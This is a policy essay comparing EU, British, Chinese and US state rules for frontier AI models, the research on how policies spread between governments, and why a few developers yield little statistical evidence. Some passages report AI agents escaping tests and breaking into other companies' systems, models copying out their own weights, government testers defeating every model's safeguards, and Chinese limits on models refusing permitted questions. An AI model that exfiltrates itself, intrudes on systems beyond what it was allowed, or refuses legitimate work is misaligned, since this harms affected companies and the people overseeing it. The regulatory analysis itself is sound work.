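Some of the duties concern the company's organisation more than the model. Under the code, a developer must say who oversees risk, who owns each risk, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that it is sound. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for this, based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries. It is much easier for an official to find out whether a risk has an owner than whether the owner's assessment of it is right.

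The deadline for a first incident report depends on what happened:

| Incident involving the model | First report due after the company learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Europe is slower than California when death or serious injury is imminent. But the European code, unlike California's law, counts the theft of a model's weights as an incident even if nobody is hurt. It also covers a model that copies its own weights out.

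The full reports go to the AI Office. Companies publish only summaries, and only where these help people assess or reduce the risk. This protects secrets, including some that an attacker could use, but it also keeps legislators in Illinois or Seoul from learning much from Europe's results.

### What the Omnibus changed

The EU can revise its rules at several speeds. Amending the Act requires a vote of the European Parliament and the agreement of the member states. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a quicker procedure, and it plans to review the code at least every two years. Companies must reassess their own frameworks every year. Because AI can change a lot in two years, the code leaves most technical choices to the companies. This is sensible, but it makes it harder to say exactly what the EU is testing.

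The Digital Omnibus of July 2026, a package of amendments, changed the Act before some of its main parts had taken effect. It mostly concerned "high-risk" systems, such as programs that sort job applicants. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the rules for standalone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2028. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It did not postpone the duties for the largest general-purpose models.

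The EU delayed the high-risk rules before they had applied to anyone, so the delay can hardly be called a lesson from experience. Preparations were behind, though. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their point of contact for market surveillance would be. The member states' lateness matters less for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises directly.

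### The AI Office starts asking questions

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, access models to evaluate them, and require changes. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

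The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, found the office very cooperative until August and thinks it now expects companies to have used the year to prepare. More than thirty companies received requests. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, describes two sets of questions, one on safety and one on copyright and transparency. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

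These requests followed a summer in which AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously made this threat in connection with particular incidents. However, a recall could not retrieve model weights that had already been published.

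Events over the summer also revealed a possible gap in the Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, argues that the Act's duties may therefore not apply to such models, however dangerous the models are.

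The Commission's guidelines partly address this by treating a model's life as starting with its main training run, so if a company does sell the model in Europe, the duties reach back to before the launch. Stan also reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Models that a company never intends to sell are harder to cover. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高's Yicai article. An authority that waits for a product launch could easily miss a failure inside a laboratory.

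### British testing by agreement

Britain has no frontier AI law. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but in November 2026 a committee of MPs found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Existing regulators apply their ordinary powers to AI in their own areas, such as data protection, medicines or broadcasting. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the result patchy and confused, because many regulators deal with some of the harms but no single body coordinates their work.

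Britain does have the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The AI minister told Parliament that it employs more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Developers give it access to their models, often before release, and its staff test what the models can do and how well their safeguards hold. In October 2026 they were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

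In a December 2025 review of its first two years of testing, the institute reported that its experts had defeated the safeguards of every system they tried, though this was getting harder. They needed about ten minutes to find a general method of getting forbidden biological advice from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. That delay would not stop a determined expert, but it might stop most other people.

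Some of this work has led to changes. Anthropic rebuilt part of its safeguards in 2025 after testers from the British institute and its American counterpart found ways around them. This benefited everyone who used the model, including people in countries with no testers of their own. The accountants' body ICAEW reports in *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice on managing AI agents after the institute reported on their risks.

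The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's work but points out that it is not a regulator. The institute cannot require a company to show it a new model, tell it about an incident, or act when it thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does. Most of the leading developers are also outside British jurisdiction.

Narayan told Parliament that Britain had been working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to unreleased models. The wording suggests that ministers did not take access for granted. They had some reason to worry after Washington's export directive in June, since the US government might block British scientists' access even if a company is willing to grant it.

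### Britain's cyber bill

In October 2026 the British government began to add some legal powers through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect services such as hospitals, energy and water. Narayan said ministers were considering how to have near misses identified and reported, which would cover something the American state laws largely leave out. The Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that officials were planning for incidents in which AI agents cause harm faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are used to.

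The British government tabled an AI amendment to the bill on 19 October. The details would come later, in secondary legislation and after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that, after hardly any debate, the clause would let ministers inspect developers anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. On Smith's reading, the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company used its model. This is much narrower than a law on frontier models because it depends on who the customers are, so a dangerous model that no British hospital or power company used might not be covered.

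Smith also worries that Britain will lose access to models it cannot build for itself, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU relative to the United States. These figures don't obviously support the complaint. Britain had no frontier law, so something else must explain most of its 7%. The EU's figure is only four percentage points higher, and privacy or competition law may explain part of that gap. Still, a delay of some months could matter to a defender who needs the newest model to find flaws before attackers do.

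### How a Chinese service gets approval

China built up its rules in stages. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to enter them in a national registry within ten working days of starting the service. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, also require a security assessment. In practice, a public chatbot needs approval before it launches, though officials call the process "filing". This rule has been national from the start, although China often tries out policies in a few places first.

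A filing goes roughly like this:

1. The company works out whether it has to file. Almost any chatbot open to the public in mainland China counts. A tool that a company uses only internally does not.
2. It checks its training data against a technical standard from 2024, which became a national standard in 2025. Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer.
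4. It tests the model. At least 90% of the answers to a sample of 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones.
5. It sends the results, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and other documents to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there read the papers and question the model themselves, and may send the company away to make changes.
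6. The national office reviews the application and can test the model again. If it approves, it publishes the service's name, and the service must display its filing number.

Companies that build a product on somebody else's approved model usually go through a simpler provincial registration. The Cyberspace Administration had approved 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. At that rate, the total is now likely to be far higher.

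The review covers 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The first group includes terrorism and violence as well as political subversion and damage to the country's image. Chinese and European reviewers might both fail a model for promoting terrorism, but a Chinese reviewer could also fail one for answering accurately about Tiananmen Square.

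Even for the risks it covers, a test of this size will probably miss rare faults. Suppose that a model gives a seriously dangerous answer to one question in 10,000. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions would have about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of missing the fault. If the service answered a million such questions a day, it would give about 100 dangerous answers daily. Testers can improve the odds by aiming their questions at a particular danger, as the British institute does, but they have to suspect the danger first.

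China's 2024 standard directs companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or alter itself, and for its use in making malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these severe risks. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers weapons and loss of human control in more detail, but it is guidance rather than a condition of approval.

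The filing system also does little to control published weights. Many of the safeguards that officials check, such as keyword filters, are part of the service around the model, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. The British MPs note that Chinese developers increasingly publish their weights. A system that supervises what Chinese users read may do little to protect people in other countries.

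The Chinese government has been willing to revise its rules. An April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer of a large model could do. The final version, issued three months later, required them to take effective measures to improve the data. The regulator can also rewrite the technical standard without a new law. Outsiders learn less from this process than they could, because the regulator publishes the names of approved services but not its test results or the failed applications.

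### Which mistakes would each approach reveal?

| | EU | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Binding process duties | Voluntary testing | Binding review before launch |
| When it applies | Mainly to models for the EU market, before and after launch | When a company grants access | Before a public service opens |
| Who sees the results | The AI Office; the public gets some summaries | The institute and the company; the public gets some findings | Provincial and national officials; the public gets a list of approvals |
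| How it changes | New law, a new threshold or a revised code | The institute can change its tests at once | New measures or technical standards |

China's review is good at catching frequent, visible faults in what a model writes. It would probably catch a chatbot that insults minorities or invents medical advice before its public release. It would probably miss a rare ability that nobody tested for, and it does not cover models that a company keeps internal.

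The EU's duties are better at revealing negligence than good-faith mistakes. If a developer never tested for biological misuse, or ignored its own warning level, the AI Office should be able to see this in the documents, even if no harm followed. But if the standard tests cannot detect a dangerous ability, the documents will look much the same as they would for a safe model. The AI Office can run its own evaluations, though it needs staff who know what to look for.

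The British institute's main strength is that its experts can discover weaknesses the developer overlooked and can change their methods within days when models change. But they learn nothing about models they do not examine, and the companies with the most to hide have the most reason not to volunteer. If only careful companies take part, the results will make the industry look safer than it is.

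Governments also need to know when a rule is too strict, and all three systems are worse at detecting that. China limits how often a model may refuse permitted questions, which is an unusual attempt to measure overcaution, but it has no comparable measure of the services that companies gave up trying to launch. Delayed releases in Europe can be counted, but the count doesn't show how many the AI Act caused. Britain's testing doesn't prohibit anything, so it provides no direct evidence about the drawbacks of a ban or a compulsory delay.

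The three approaches could work well together, since the British institute's methods would be useful to an AI Office with the power to act on the results. None of the three jurisdictions requires an official to test a frontier model for catastrophic risks and approve it before the developer publishes its weights. Chinese officials must approve a service but mainly test its content. EU officials receive a risk report but need not approve it, and British officials may find the danger but have no power to stop the release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and China and the EU have not fully closed that gap either.

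## Do governments learn from each other's AI laws, or copy them?

The methods British testers develop could help officials in Brussels or Illinois, but only if some government pays for the work and others use the results. Economists have mostly studied why governments might not bother to experiment, and political scientists how policies spread once somebody has tried them.

A government that tries a new policy suffers the consequences if it fails, while other governments can learn from the result without taking that risk. Susan Rose-Ackerman showed in a 1980 model that politicians who want to stay in office take fewer risks with new policies when they can borrow from a neighbour. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) credits her with also showing that governments acting separately may waste effort by duplicating each other's trials.

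Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, asked when a national government would experiment more than local ones. In the model, two regions choose between a familiar policy and a new one of unknown value, and a national government has to choose the same policy for both. If the regions are alike, each can learn a lot from a trial in the other. Each then has more reason to wait for the other to try the policy first, and the national government experiments more than they do. Adding regions strengthens the incentive to wait. But if there are several new policies to try, a region may learn more by testing one that its neighbour hasn't tried, and local governments may then experiment more.

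Cai and Treisman point out that national governments can also run local trials. A 2003 survey counted well over 100 pilot schemes in Britain in the previous five years and raised the concern that officials might run out of untouched places to test. In Cai and Treisman's model, local governments run too few trials and a national government usually runs too many, because national politicians need to win only a majority of districts and can try risky policies on the rest. They add that if trials harm neighbouring districts, a national government may run fewer of them, and people will be better off.

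When one government tries out an AI rule, other places can learn from the trial, but it may also put them in danger. A selfish government ignores both effects. Ignoring what others learn leads it to experiment too little, and ignoring the danger to them leads it to experiment too much. If states act selfishly, we should expect too few trials of strict rules on frontier models, because a state that runs one risks losing business while other states share the knowledge and any extra safety. We should also expect too many trials of lax rules, because these may attract business to the state while other states share the danger.

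### Why neighbours may choose the wrong experiments

Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, noticed that earlier models had asked how many experiments governments would run but not which ones. Their own model has two districts and three stages:

1. Each district chooses a type of policy, such as a more or less market-friendly health reform.
2. Each decides whether to pay a cost k to experiment with its policy. The experiment succeeds with probability p, which raises the policy's value by 1.
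3. Both see the results, and each either keeps its own policy or switches to the other's.

A district's payoff rises by 1 if the policy it ends up with has succeeded. It falls by a penalty that grows with the distance between that policy and the type the district likes best, and by k if the district experimented.

Suppose that p is 1/3 and k is 1/4, as in their numerical example. A district on its own should experiment, because the average gain of 1/3 exceeds the cost of 1/4. But if a neighbour with identical tastes is already experimenting, the district gains from its own experiment only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The chance of that is 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9, which is less than 1/4, so the district waits. The pair is worse off, because a second experiment would be worth 2/9 to each district, or 4/9 in total, which is more than it costs.

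If districts have different preferences, copying is less attractive because the borrowed policy fits less well. A district can therefore stop its neighbour from waiting to copy it by picking a policy the neighbour would dislike, so the neighbour has to run its own experiment. Both districts do this, even though it moves each of them away from what it wants.

The table below works out the result when the districts' favourite policies are 0.3 apart and the penalty is the square of the distance.

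| | Distance between the two policies | Average payoff to each district |
|---|---|---|
| The best plan for both | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Each district chooses for itself | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Each chooses, knowing that one policy will later apply to both | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The best plan brings the two districts' policies closer together than their tastes are, so that either district could use the other's success. Left to themselves, the districts choose policies almost three times as far apart as their tastes. This produces plenty of variety, but makes each experiment less useful to the other district than it could have been.

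The last row shows how even a clumsy central government can help. After the results are in, it imposes one of the two policies on both districts. If only one policy has succeeded, it picks that one. Otherwise it picks the one closer to the typical voter's taste. This is wasteful in itself, because a district may have to give up a policy that works. But each district now wants its own policy to win, so it is keener to experiment, and its neighbour no longer has to do as much to keep it from waiting. Callander and Harstad compare this to a tournament in which the loser must adopt the winner's policy.

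The remedy works only if an experiment is more likely to fail than to succeed. With many districts, the chance of success has to be even lower, below one in fifty if there are fifty states. Otherwise somebody will probably succeed anyway, and forcing everyone to adopt the same policy does more harm than good. An extension of the model adds a benefit from having the same policy as one's neighbour. Harmonising is always better if that benefit is large enough, which a company selling the same AI model in every state would say it is.

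In the model, the central government chooses only after districts have experimented and everyone has seen the results. California's car-emission rules and the national law of 1967 followed roughly that order. But with frontier AI, states have been adopting the same text, and Congress has been considering a national standard, before anyone has seen many results.

### Four ways a policy can spread

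When a government adopts its neighbour's policy, it may or may not have learned that the policy works. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguish four reasons for adopting it:

- **Learning:** the policy worked elsewhere.
- **Competition:** the neighbour's policy affects local business, so the government has to respond.
- **Imitation:** the government wants to resemble the one it copies, whatever the policy does. Shipan and Volden compare this to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did.
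- **Coercion:** somebody more powerful applies pressure, as Washington did when it threatened to withhold highway money from states with low drinking ages.

Learning and copying are hard to tell apart because in both cases one government acts and another follows. Shipan and Volden tried to distinguish them by studying smoking rules in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. The rules covered government buildings, restaurants and young people's access to cigarettes.

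For learning, they measured the share of a state's population already living under the same kind of local rule. For competition, they divided the total population of nearby cities without the rule by the city's own population. If a town and a neighbouring city five times its size both lack a restaurant rule, the town scores 5 and the city 0.2, because the town has more to lose if smokers go elsewhere for dinner. For imitation, they checked whether the nearest bigger city had the rule. For coercion, they checked whether the state had passed its own law or forbidden cities to pass theirs.

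They found evidence of all four. The effect of imitation faded quickly, as one would expect if a city either follows the leader at once or loses interest. The other effects lasted longer. Larger cities were better at learning, worried less about competition and imitated less. This is discouraging for small governments, which have the most to gain from other people's research.

The study's weak point is its measure of learning, which shows only that a city had an opportunity to learn. Shipan and Volden defend the measure by arguing that smoking rules worked and cities rarely repealed them, so a city that looked at the evidence would have found it favorable. They acknowledge that it would be harder to say what cities were learning if there were little evidence of success, and there is little such evidence for frontier AI laws.

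Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006) had better evidence because some of the policies it studied had visibly outperformed others. It compared pairs of states, year by year, as they changed their children's health insurance programmes between 1998 and 2001. States were more likely to copy a successful programme than a failing one. Success mattered most for changes that cut costs and for changes made by legislatures rather than agencies. Among these studies, this is probably the best support for the laboratories argument, but it comes from a programme that many states were running at once, with results they could compare.

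Legislators may also judge a policy's success by its political benefits. Karch (2024), in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States*, notes that they may copy a policy because they expect it to help them win re-election. In that case, they have learned about the policy's electoral value but not whether it protects anybody.

### Party and place

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied 602 state policies adopted between the 1950s and 2020. Until about 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had adopted it. Since then, the best predictor has been whether states controlled by the same party had adopted it. In recent decades, but not before, states where one party gained full control became more likely to pass laws which that party favoured.

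Their clearest example is the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, under the Affordable Care Act. The federal government paid the whole cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90% after that. Republican states had more people who would have benefited, but they were slower to join and many did not join. When states first adopted Medicaid in the 1960s, a state's politics made almost no difference to when it did so.

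These patterns don't prove motives, and states with the same party in power may simply want the same things. But party control still had an effect after accounting for differences in voters' opinions. DellaVigna and Kim also sorted some policies by whether economists had found them effective, and party had become more important for both the effective and ineffective ones. If states were mainly learning from each other, the effective policies should have shown a different trend.

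Their data do not record whether a state later repealed a policy, because repeals are rare. Yet in the last step of the laboratories argument, governments drop the rules that failed. Repeals may be rare because most of these policies succeeded, but it seems at least as likely that legislatures seldom go back to check.

Even a government that runs trials to learn can draw the wrong lessons from them. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied policy pilots that the central government ran over four decades. More than 80% took place in localities richer than average. Local officials who hoped for promotion also put extra resources into making the pilots succeed, an effort nobody could repeat across the country. The central government did not fully allow for either problem, so it expected too much of some policies when it extended them nationwide.

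People could misjudge frontier AI laws in the same way. California has a large government and many leading developers and experts, so a law that works there might not work in a smaller state. Developers also have an incentive to comply unusually well while Congress is deciding how strictly to regulate them. Good results in the first year of S.B. 53 would be encouraging, but they might not predict how well the law works later.

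### What New York could have known

New York's rewriting of the RAISE Act is the simplest case to test, because the dates rule out the possibility that New York copied California's S.B. 53 for its results. Governor Hochul and the legislators agreed to adopt much of S.B. 53's text before it took effect. When she signed the amendment, the California law had been in effect for less than three months and had produced hardly any results.

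New York could have learned from California, in Karch's political sense, that a governor would sign such a law and that the industry would tolerate it. CSIS suggests that the final version of S.B. 53 had a "lock-in effect", after which the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards it. Federal pressure may also have played a part, since President Trump's executive order against "onerous" state AI laws was issued the same month. Competition may have mattered too, because a state with stricter rules than California's might fear that developers would avoid it. The dates do not show how much each of these factors mattered.

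Party control is another possible explanation, since California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and legislatures when they passed their laws. But three states are too few to establish a pattern, and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, helped write the federal bill.

Some of New York's changes may have come from thinking harder about the problem. An earlier version of the RAISE Act singled out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. CSIS thinks this was a response to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and that legislators later removed the provision probably because they realised developers could make small but powerful models with other techniques. That concern was sound, and legislators did not need an experiment to identify it. But they replaced the provision with California's threshold of 10^26 operations, which may miss small, powerful models however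 developers make them.

That number comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, when officials needed a way to pick out models more powerful than any then available. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but S.B. 1047, S.B. 53, the RAISE Act and S.B. 315 all use the same number. According to CSIS, negotiators of the EU's AI Act also used it as a benchmark, though they settled on a figure ten times lower.

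The choice of threshold affects how many models a law covers. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. No government had compared the two thresholds by checking whether the models between them caused more trouble than smaller ones. The American states agree on 10^26 largely because they started from the same document, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is the right number.

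### The same people in several rooms

CSIS doubts that American and European rules resemble each other because Europe exported its law. It describes a "coevolution", in which governments and companies developed similar ideas at the same time, with many of the same people involved. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported S.B. 1047 and, soon after the veto, began chairing a working group on the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani helped write California's report on frontier AI and was vice-chair of another working group on the code. State legislators coordinated their bills, and some of the same campaigning organisations, a few with the same funders, took part on both sides of the Atlantic, as did Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

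Few people know much about frontier models, so governments have good reason to consult the same experts. Experts who have watched one negotiation can also warn the next government about mistakes. But when several governments adopt the same safety framework after hearing from the same advisers, they have not reached that conclusion independently. The laws also partly copied the industry, since companies were already publishing such frameworks.

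Counting copied text would help show how much governments copy each other. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) does this for the advice that 35 states and Puerto Rico have given schools about AI. School guidance is very different from frontier safety, but researchers have rarely traced where states got their ideas about AI.

The 36 documents cited other states 61 times. In 53 cases, they only listed the other state's work as a reference or resource. In the other eight, they took something specific from it, as Ohio did with a Washington model for how students should use AI. Most citations were to a few states that had published early. Of the 36 documents, 28 cited TeachAI, an initiative that offers a ready-made template. Wyoming used parts of the template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it.

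Memon and colleagues also compared all the documents with TeachAI's guidance and found 88 nearly identical sentences. Neighbouring states shared no more sources than distant ones did, and the topics a state covered had little to do with which party governed it. So the party effect that DellaVigna and Kim found is not universal, and it may be weaker for non-binding advice that attracts little attention.

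States copied the text of each other's laws long before AI. Strumpf retells how ten other states copied a 1931 California fair-trade law verbatim, including two serious typographical errors. Legislators who had studied how the law worked would presumably have noticed them.

### European words without European force

The EU's ideas about regulating AI have spread more widely than its legal requirements. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined rules in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have regional influence but no frontier developer. They looked for provisions on assessing serious risks, testing models, prohibiting some uses or abilities, and reporting incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these four subjects, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law.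 None of the other 19 jurisdictions shared the EU's legal requirement that developers evaluate their models.

The gap may reflect good judgement. A country without a frontier developer has little power over how such companies train their models, and a strict law that it cannot enforce may be worse than none. But the gap also means that most of these governments are not testing the EU's approach, because nobody can learn whether a duty to assess risk works from a country that has adopted only the vocabulary.

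Copying can also go wrong because places differ. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that the AI Act is influencing other countries in some of the same ways as the EU's data protection law did. It also reports that critics worry about exporting European rules to countries with different norms, economies and capacity for enforcement. In Callander and Harstad's model, too, a policy that succeeds in one district may not suit its neighbour.

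Policies with similar labels may contain quite different rules. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared public lists of the AI systems that governments use. Most lists shared a few basic items, such as descriptions of the systems, but the lists did not become significantly more alike over time or within regions.

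The Brussels effect could still carry European rules to companies in countries that don't copy them. One reason for doubt, Schwab and colleagues report, is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documents only for European customers. But this would not let the developer avoid the safety measures in the EU's code that apply to the model itself.

Early evidence of the AI Act's influence was slight. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that among the providers studied, only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the Act in its privacy documents. However, the Commission could not yet enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and privacy policies are unlikely to show changes in safety testing.

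### What would count as learning?

In the sense the laboratories argument needs, a government learns from another's AI law if evidence about the law's results changes what it does. For that to happen, the law must have been in force long enough to have results, and officials elsewhere must have seen those results and, because of them, acted differently than they otherwise would have.

Das and Guha caution that governments facing similar problems can adopt similar rules without any contact. To find out how a policy spread, researchers need evidence of a connection, such as a borrowed template, technical help or officials' own account of their decisions. For AI laws, they would probably learn more from committee records and drafts than from another count of how many states have the same requirement.

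California's first summary of incidents, due in January 2027, will offer an early test of whether states learn from each other's AI laws. Suppose it shows that companies reported almost nothing under S.B. 53 in a year when the press described several alarming failures. If New York and Illinois then widened their definitions of an incident, they would be learning from California. They would also be learning if the summary showed that a duty was costly and useless and they removed it from their own laws. An accident can prompt revisions too, as those of 2026 have begun to do, but it usually provides more evidence about the danger than about which law handles it best.

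By this standard, governments have learned very little from frontier AI laws so far, because the laws are too new to have produced much evidence. The agreement among them should therefore not be treated as evidence of what works.

### Is copying so bad?

Legislators can reasonably reply that they don't need an experiment to justify a sensible minimum. If a law mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, the worst likely outcome is some wasted paperwork. Copying spares a small legislature from drafting a technical law without technical staff. It also saves companies money, since they can use one set of definitions and write one framework instead of three. In Callander and Harstad's extension, a large enough benefit from having the same policy outweighs the loss of variety, which supports the legislators' reply.

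The reply is convincing for many of the details. Nobody gains much from three slightly different definitions of a frontier developer, and a common format would make incident reports easier to compare. Copying can even improve an experiment. Illinois kept most of California's template and added an annual audit, which makes the effect of audits easier to isolate because the two laws differ in fewer other ways.

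The case for copying is less convincing for provisions that determine what information governments collect. If every state copies a threshold that excludes dangerous small models, no state will collect information about them. Schwab and colleagues found that many of the rules they studied had the same gaps that other researchers had identified in California's and the EU's laws. The rules had no way to add up small related incidents, no general duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. Not all of these governments copied the gaps from others, but copying can easily spread them.

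A state that copies a poor rule on paperwork can amend it the next year, but an amendment can't undo the public release of a dangerous model's weights. Before copying a rule meant to prevent irreversible failures, a legislature should therefore look for a better reason to believe it works than the fact that California has passed it.

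## Can anyone tell which rules work when there are so few developers?

New York and Illinois can learn from S.B. 53 only if somebody can work out what it changed. Researchers can reliably measure a drug's effects by giving it to some patients and not to others, then comparing the two groups. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) say regulators can rely on such trials because reviewers usually know what might go wrong, such as liver damage, and because side effects are common enough for statistics to apply. They think frontier AI fits this model badly, partly because nobody can list all the possible harms and partly because the harms can spread.

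Comparing laws requires much the same conditions as a drug trial. The rule must apply to some companies but not to similar ones, it must not affect the companies it doesn't cover, and there must be enough bad outcomes to compare.

Only three known models were above the American FLOP threshold in May 2026, so researchers have very few frontier AI companies to compare. When they can't run experiments, economists often compare companies just above a legal cut-off with companies just below it, but there are hardly any frontier developers on either side of the $500 million revenue line.

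The same companies also fall under several sets of rules at once. Google has to comply with S.B. 53, has signed the EU's code of practice and lets the British institute test its models. If its next model turns out to be unusually safe, the reason could be any of these three or something else.

The effect of Illinois's audit requirement will be hard to isolate, even though the rest of the law closely follows California's. The companies Illinois will audit are mostly the ones California already regulates, and an audit covers the whole company, so there will be no unaudited Californian developers of the same size to compare them with. Texas cannot serve as the control group either, because Texans use the same models as Californians.

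Comparing results before and after a law takes effect is also difficult. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, just after a summer of alarming incidents, and the New York and Illinois laws start on the same day in January 2027. Models also change every few months. A rise in incidents after the state laws start could mean that the new laws had failed, that models had become more capable, or that companies had started looking harder for incidents.

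None of this applies to rules on how people use AI. For example, thousands of employers under different state laws screen job applicants with software, and unfair rejections are common enough to count.

### How little a quiet record proves

Suppose five developers operate under a law for two years, a total of ten developer-years, and none of them causes a catastrophe. If each developer has a chance p of causing a catastrophe each year, and the chances are independent, the probability of this record is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. The record therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly rate per developer is below about 26%. At that rate, the five developers would have a 78% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in any given year.

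| Developer-years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

People easily read too much into such records. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. By the same arithmetic, nine safe launches cannot rule out a failure rate of 28% per launch.

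Comparing two rules takes far more data than judging one. Suppose that developers under a light rule have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and developers under a strict rule have a 1% chance. A study that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, needs this many developer-years on each side:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

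The two error rates determine the first bracket. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.01, n is about 2,300 developer-years per rule. Ten developers, five under each rule, would take about 460 years to supply the data and would cause about 70 catastrophes in that time.

A legislator does not need that much certainty to act and could start with a guess and update it, but the update would be small. Someone who thought the 1% and 2% rates equally likely, and then saw ten developer-years without incident, should move from 50–50 to about 53–47 in favor of the 1% rate.

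### Learning from what nearly happened

March, Sproull and Tamuz took up this difficulty in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), which discusses how organisations can learn from events that rarely or never happen. They argue that what happened is only one of many things that could have happened, so an organisation that counts only actual disasters ignores most of its evidence. It can also study a single event in great detail and collect rival explanations of it, examine "near-histories" (events that almost took place), and simulate other possible events. They warn that people in an organisation may agree on what an event meant and still be wrong.

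Aviation shows how useful it can be to learn from near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots.

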